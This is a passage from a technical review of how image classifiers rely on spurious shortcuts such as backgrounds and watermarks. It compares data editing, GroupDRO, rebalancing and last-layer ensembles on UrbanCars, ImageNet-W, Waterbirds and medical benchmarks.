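| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Cutout | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
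| CF+F | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels, almost tripled the drop in accuracy from mismatched backgrounds. Li and colleagues also count Cutout, AugMix and CF+F as making one shortcut worse, but each did so by less than a percentage point. *Inference Dynamics* reports a test set of 1,000 images, so about 250 have only the background mismatched, and one point is two or three images. CF+F combines Chang and colleagues' two kinds of edit, one to the object and one to the background. Treating it as a failure is misleading because it sharply reduced the drop in accuracy when both features were mismatched.

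The results with incomplete group labels are much clearer. GroupDRO with background labels more than doubled the loss from mismatched objects, and object labels had the reverse effect. Discarding images to equalise the groups by object label alone raised the background loss from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

Methods that infer the groups had similar trouble. Some train a network briefly and treat its mistakes as the exceptions to the shortcut. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT, one of these methods, increased the object loss to 13.3 points when it used the mistakes made after one pass, and the background loss to 23.3 points when it used those made after two.

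### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a natural example. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its validation photographs of cartons do. To make the ImageNet-W test set, they put a similar transparent watermark on every validation image. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

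Every model tested was affected, including versions of CLIP, whose accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models, also contains watermarked cartons. Data from another source therefore doesn't help if it contains the same shortcut.

Adding watermarks at random during training reduced the overall accuracy loss from 25.4 points to 5.8. Training with edited textures or backgrounds instead raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36. Li and colleagues count this as greater reliance on the watermark, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. The overall accuracy loss from the watermark barely changed, at 25.9 points with texture edits and 25.0 with background edits.

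The proposed remedy, the last-layer ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each type of edit and one for unedited images. Another layer estimates which type of edit a test image resembles and weights the other layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced the drop in accuracy when both features were mismatched from 69.2 points to 5.9, while accuracy on the training distribution fell by only 0.9 points.

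On ImageNet, using separate final layers reduced the watermark loss to 6.2 points and the background loss from 5.2 to 3.8. A single final layer trained on all the edits reached 6.7 and 5.1. Editing all the known shortcuts therefore produced most of the improvement on watermarks, while the separate layers mattered more for backgrounds. Both versions require knowing the types of shortcut in advance.

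### Why another gap can widen

A wider gap doesn't always mean that the classifier relies more on the remaining shortcut. In Alavi's linear model, each feature adds to the score for the correct class when it matches the label and subtracts from it when it doesn't. Suppose the bird contributes 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4:

| Image | Before editing | After background edits |
|---|---|---|
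| Only the watermark mismatched | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, right | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |
| Both mismatched | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, wrong | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |

The watermark's contribution stays at 4, but accuracy falls on images with a misleading watermark because the background no longer compensates for it. Testing the network on paired images with and without the watermark would show whether its reliance on the watermark has also increased.

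In this model, editing out one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, provided the groups include every combination of matches and mismatches. Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with backgrounds and watermarks as shortcuts. Editing the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was mismatched, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Editing both backgrounds and watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

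Anyone who edits training data should therefore report results for every combination of class and shortcuts, which takes a much larger test set as the number of shortcuts grows. With two classes, two shortcuts that can each be present or absent make eight groups, and five make 64. At 500 images per group, 64 groups require 32,000 images.

### Later work on several shortcuts

Alavi's method reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars with exact edits of both features, compared with 80.5% for GroupDRO and 86.9% for DFR, which both used group labels. It averaged 72.0% with generated edits. The exact edits were possible because the images had been assembled from separate parts, so the 72.0% is a better guide to how the method would perform on ordinary photographs.

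A correction can fail even when the shortcuts are correctly identified if it damages other features. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that leave CLIP unchanged and remove directions associated with a shortcut from its output. On UrbanCars, a plain linear classifier scored 38.7% in the worst group. Two versions of one method scored 3.2% and 11.3% with shortcuts suggested by a language model, and 17.7% and 21.0% with the correct ones. The directions for background and object overlapped, so removing one probably left part of the other.

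An alternative method works without naming the shortcuts. It uses the pairs of images that CLIP represents as most similar despite their different labels. Of these pairs, 94.8% shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs with different labels. Learning to separate the similar pairs raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%.

Other approaches need more information or have less evidence behind them. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, train a separate encoder for each known spurious feature, then penalise the main network for using what the encoders have learned. The method improved worst-group accuracy by up to 8% but requires labels for every feature during training. *BiasEdit* (2026) edits images to correct for gender and age together in a smile classifier and reports improvements over ordinary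 training, which scored 46.9% in the worst group.

However, two shortcuts are not always worse than one. In *MiMu* (2025), networks trained with both background and watermark shortcuts performed better than networks trained with one of these shortcuts alone, but worse than networks trained with the other alone.

### What rebalancing added in a medical benchmark

In February 2026, Müller and Berens compared rebalancing the data with changing the model on three datasets. The tasks were to classify handwritten digits, detect effusion in chest X-rays and detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans. The spurious features were stroke thickness, the patient's sex and an artificial image filter, respectively. Each matched the label in 95% of training images.

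They rebalanced the data by repeating rare combinations. One change to the model, adversarial training, discourages it from keeping information that a second classifier could use to predict the spurious feature. The other three split the model's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the spurious feature, and penalise statistical dependence between the two, which each method measures differently.

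The table shows AUC without and with rebalancing on test images where the correlation was reversed.

| Change to the model | Digits | X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.46 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.93 → 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
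| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.93 |

Rebalancing greatly helped the distance-correlation method on X-rays but added nothing to the mutual-information one. Rebalancing alone scored 0.84 on X-rays and the best combination scored 0.85, a difference well within the variation between runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on eye scans.

The reversed test was essential. Ordinary training gave a score of 0.79 on X-rays whether the test data kept its original distribution or had no correlation between sex and effusion, so the shortcut would have seemed harmless from those two scores alone.

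Models with similar scores also differed internally. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex with 67% accuracy from the part of the representation meant for effusion. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Information about sex could become a shortcut again if someone reused the representation, though its presence doesn't prove that the effusion classifier uses it.

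Training on X-rays took two minutes with rebalancing, three minutes with the distance-correlation combination and 52 minutes with the mutual-information method. Given these results, any editing method needs to be compared with the baseline of repeating rare real images.

### Comparing editing with other methods fairly

In a fair comparison, every method has access to the same group labels. If GroupDRO has a label for every training image, the editing method should be able to use those labels to choose which images to edit. If the editing method works without them, researchers should also test GroupDRO with inferred labels. Any labels used to train an outside detector or teacher also count as labels available to the method that relies on it.

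The methods also need the same tuning data. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) proposes a "Price of Unawareness", which measures how much performance a method can lose when researchers choose its settings without group labels. The measure is relevant to methods such as DaC, which need group labels only for tuning.

Giving every method the same images can still put one at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender fitted DFR's last layer on images that the network had trained on, usually only eight per group. The network already classified most of these sets perfectly, so DFR had almost nothing to learn from them. Reserving separate images would have helped DFR but left fewer for training the original network. Reporting results with and without reserved images would show how much this choice matters.

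Editing training data takes time and money because researchers must draw masks, generate images and check them. GroupDRO's longest runs took less than two hours in Delzer and Bender's study, while generating counterfactuals one at a time can take days for a dataset of the same size. Researchers should also consider whether the same money would be better spent on group labels or new photographs.

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the benchmark most similar to one's own data. To measure similarity, they compare how well an ordinary model and one trained with equal weight on each group predict the worst test group. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious correlation is a major difficulty in Waterbirds but not in NICO++.

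### What to do when a test fails

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One group scores badly, but edited pairs show little effect | The group is small or difficult, or the edits didn't work | Calculate the interval and check the edits |
| Removing the artefact has no effect, but inserting it does | The training set lacks the artefact in one class | Add the artefact to both classes |
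| A harmless edit changes predictions too | The classifier responds to edit traces | Put matching edits in every group |
| Edited test images give good results, but real exceptions don't | The classifier treats edited images differently | Train on edited and real images in separate stages |
| One gap narrows and another widens | A second shortcut remains | Edit both features and test every combination |
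| Every group scores well, but another hospital's images don't | An unknown shortcut, or different patients or equipment | Test images without the diagnostic region |
| Results vary widely between runs | Too few validation images, or unreliable edits | Collect more real exceptions and report the spread |
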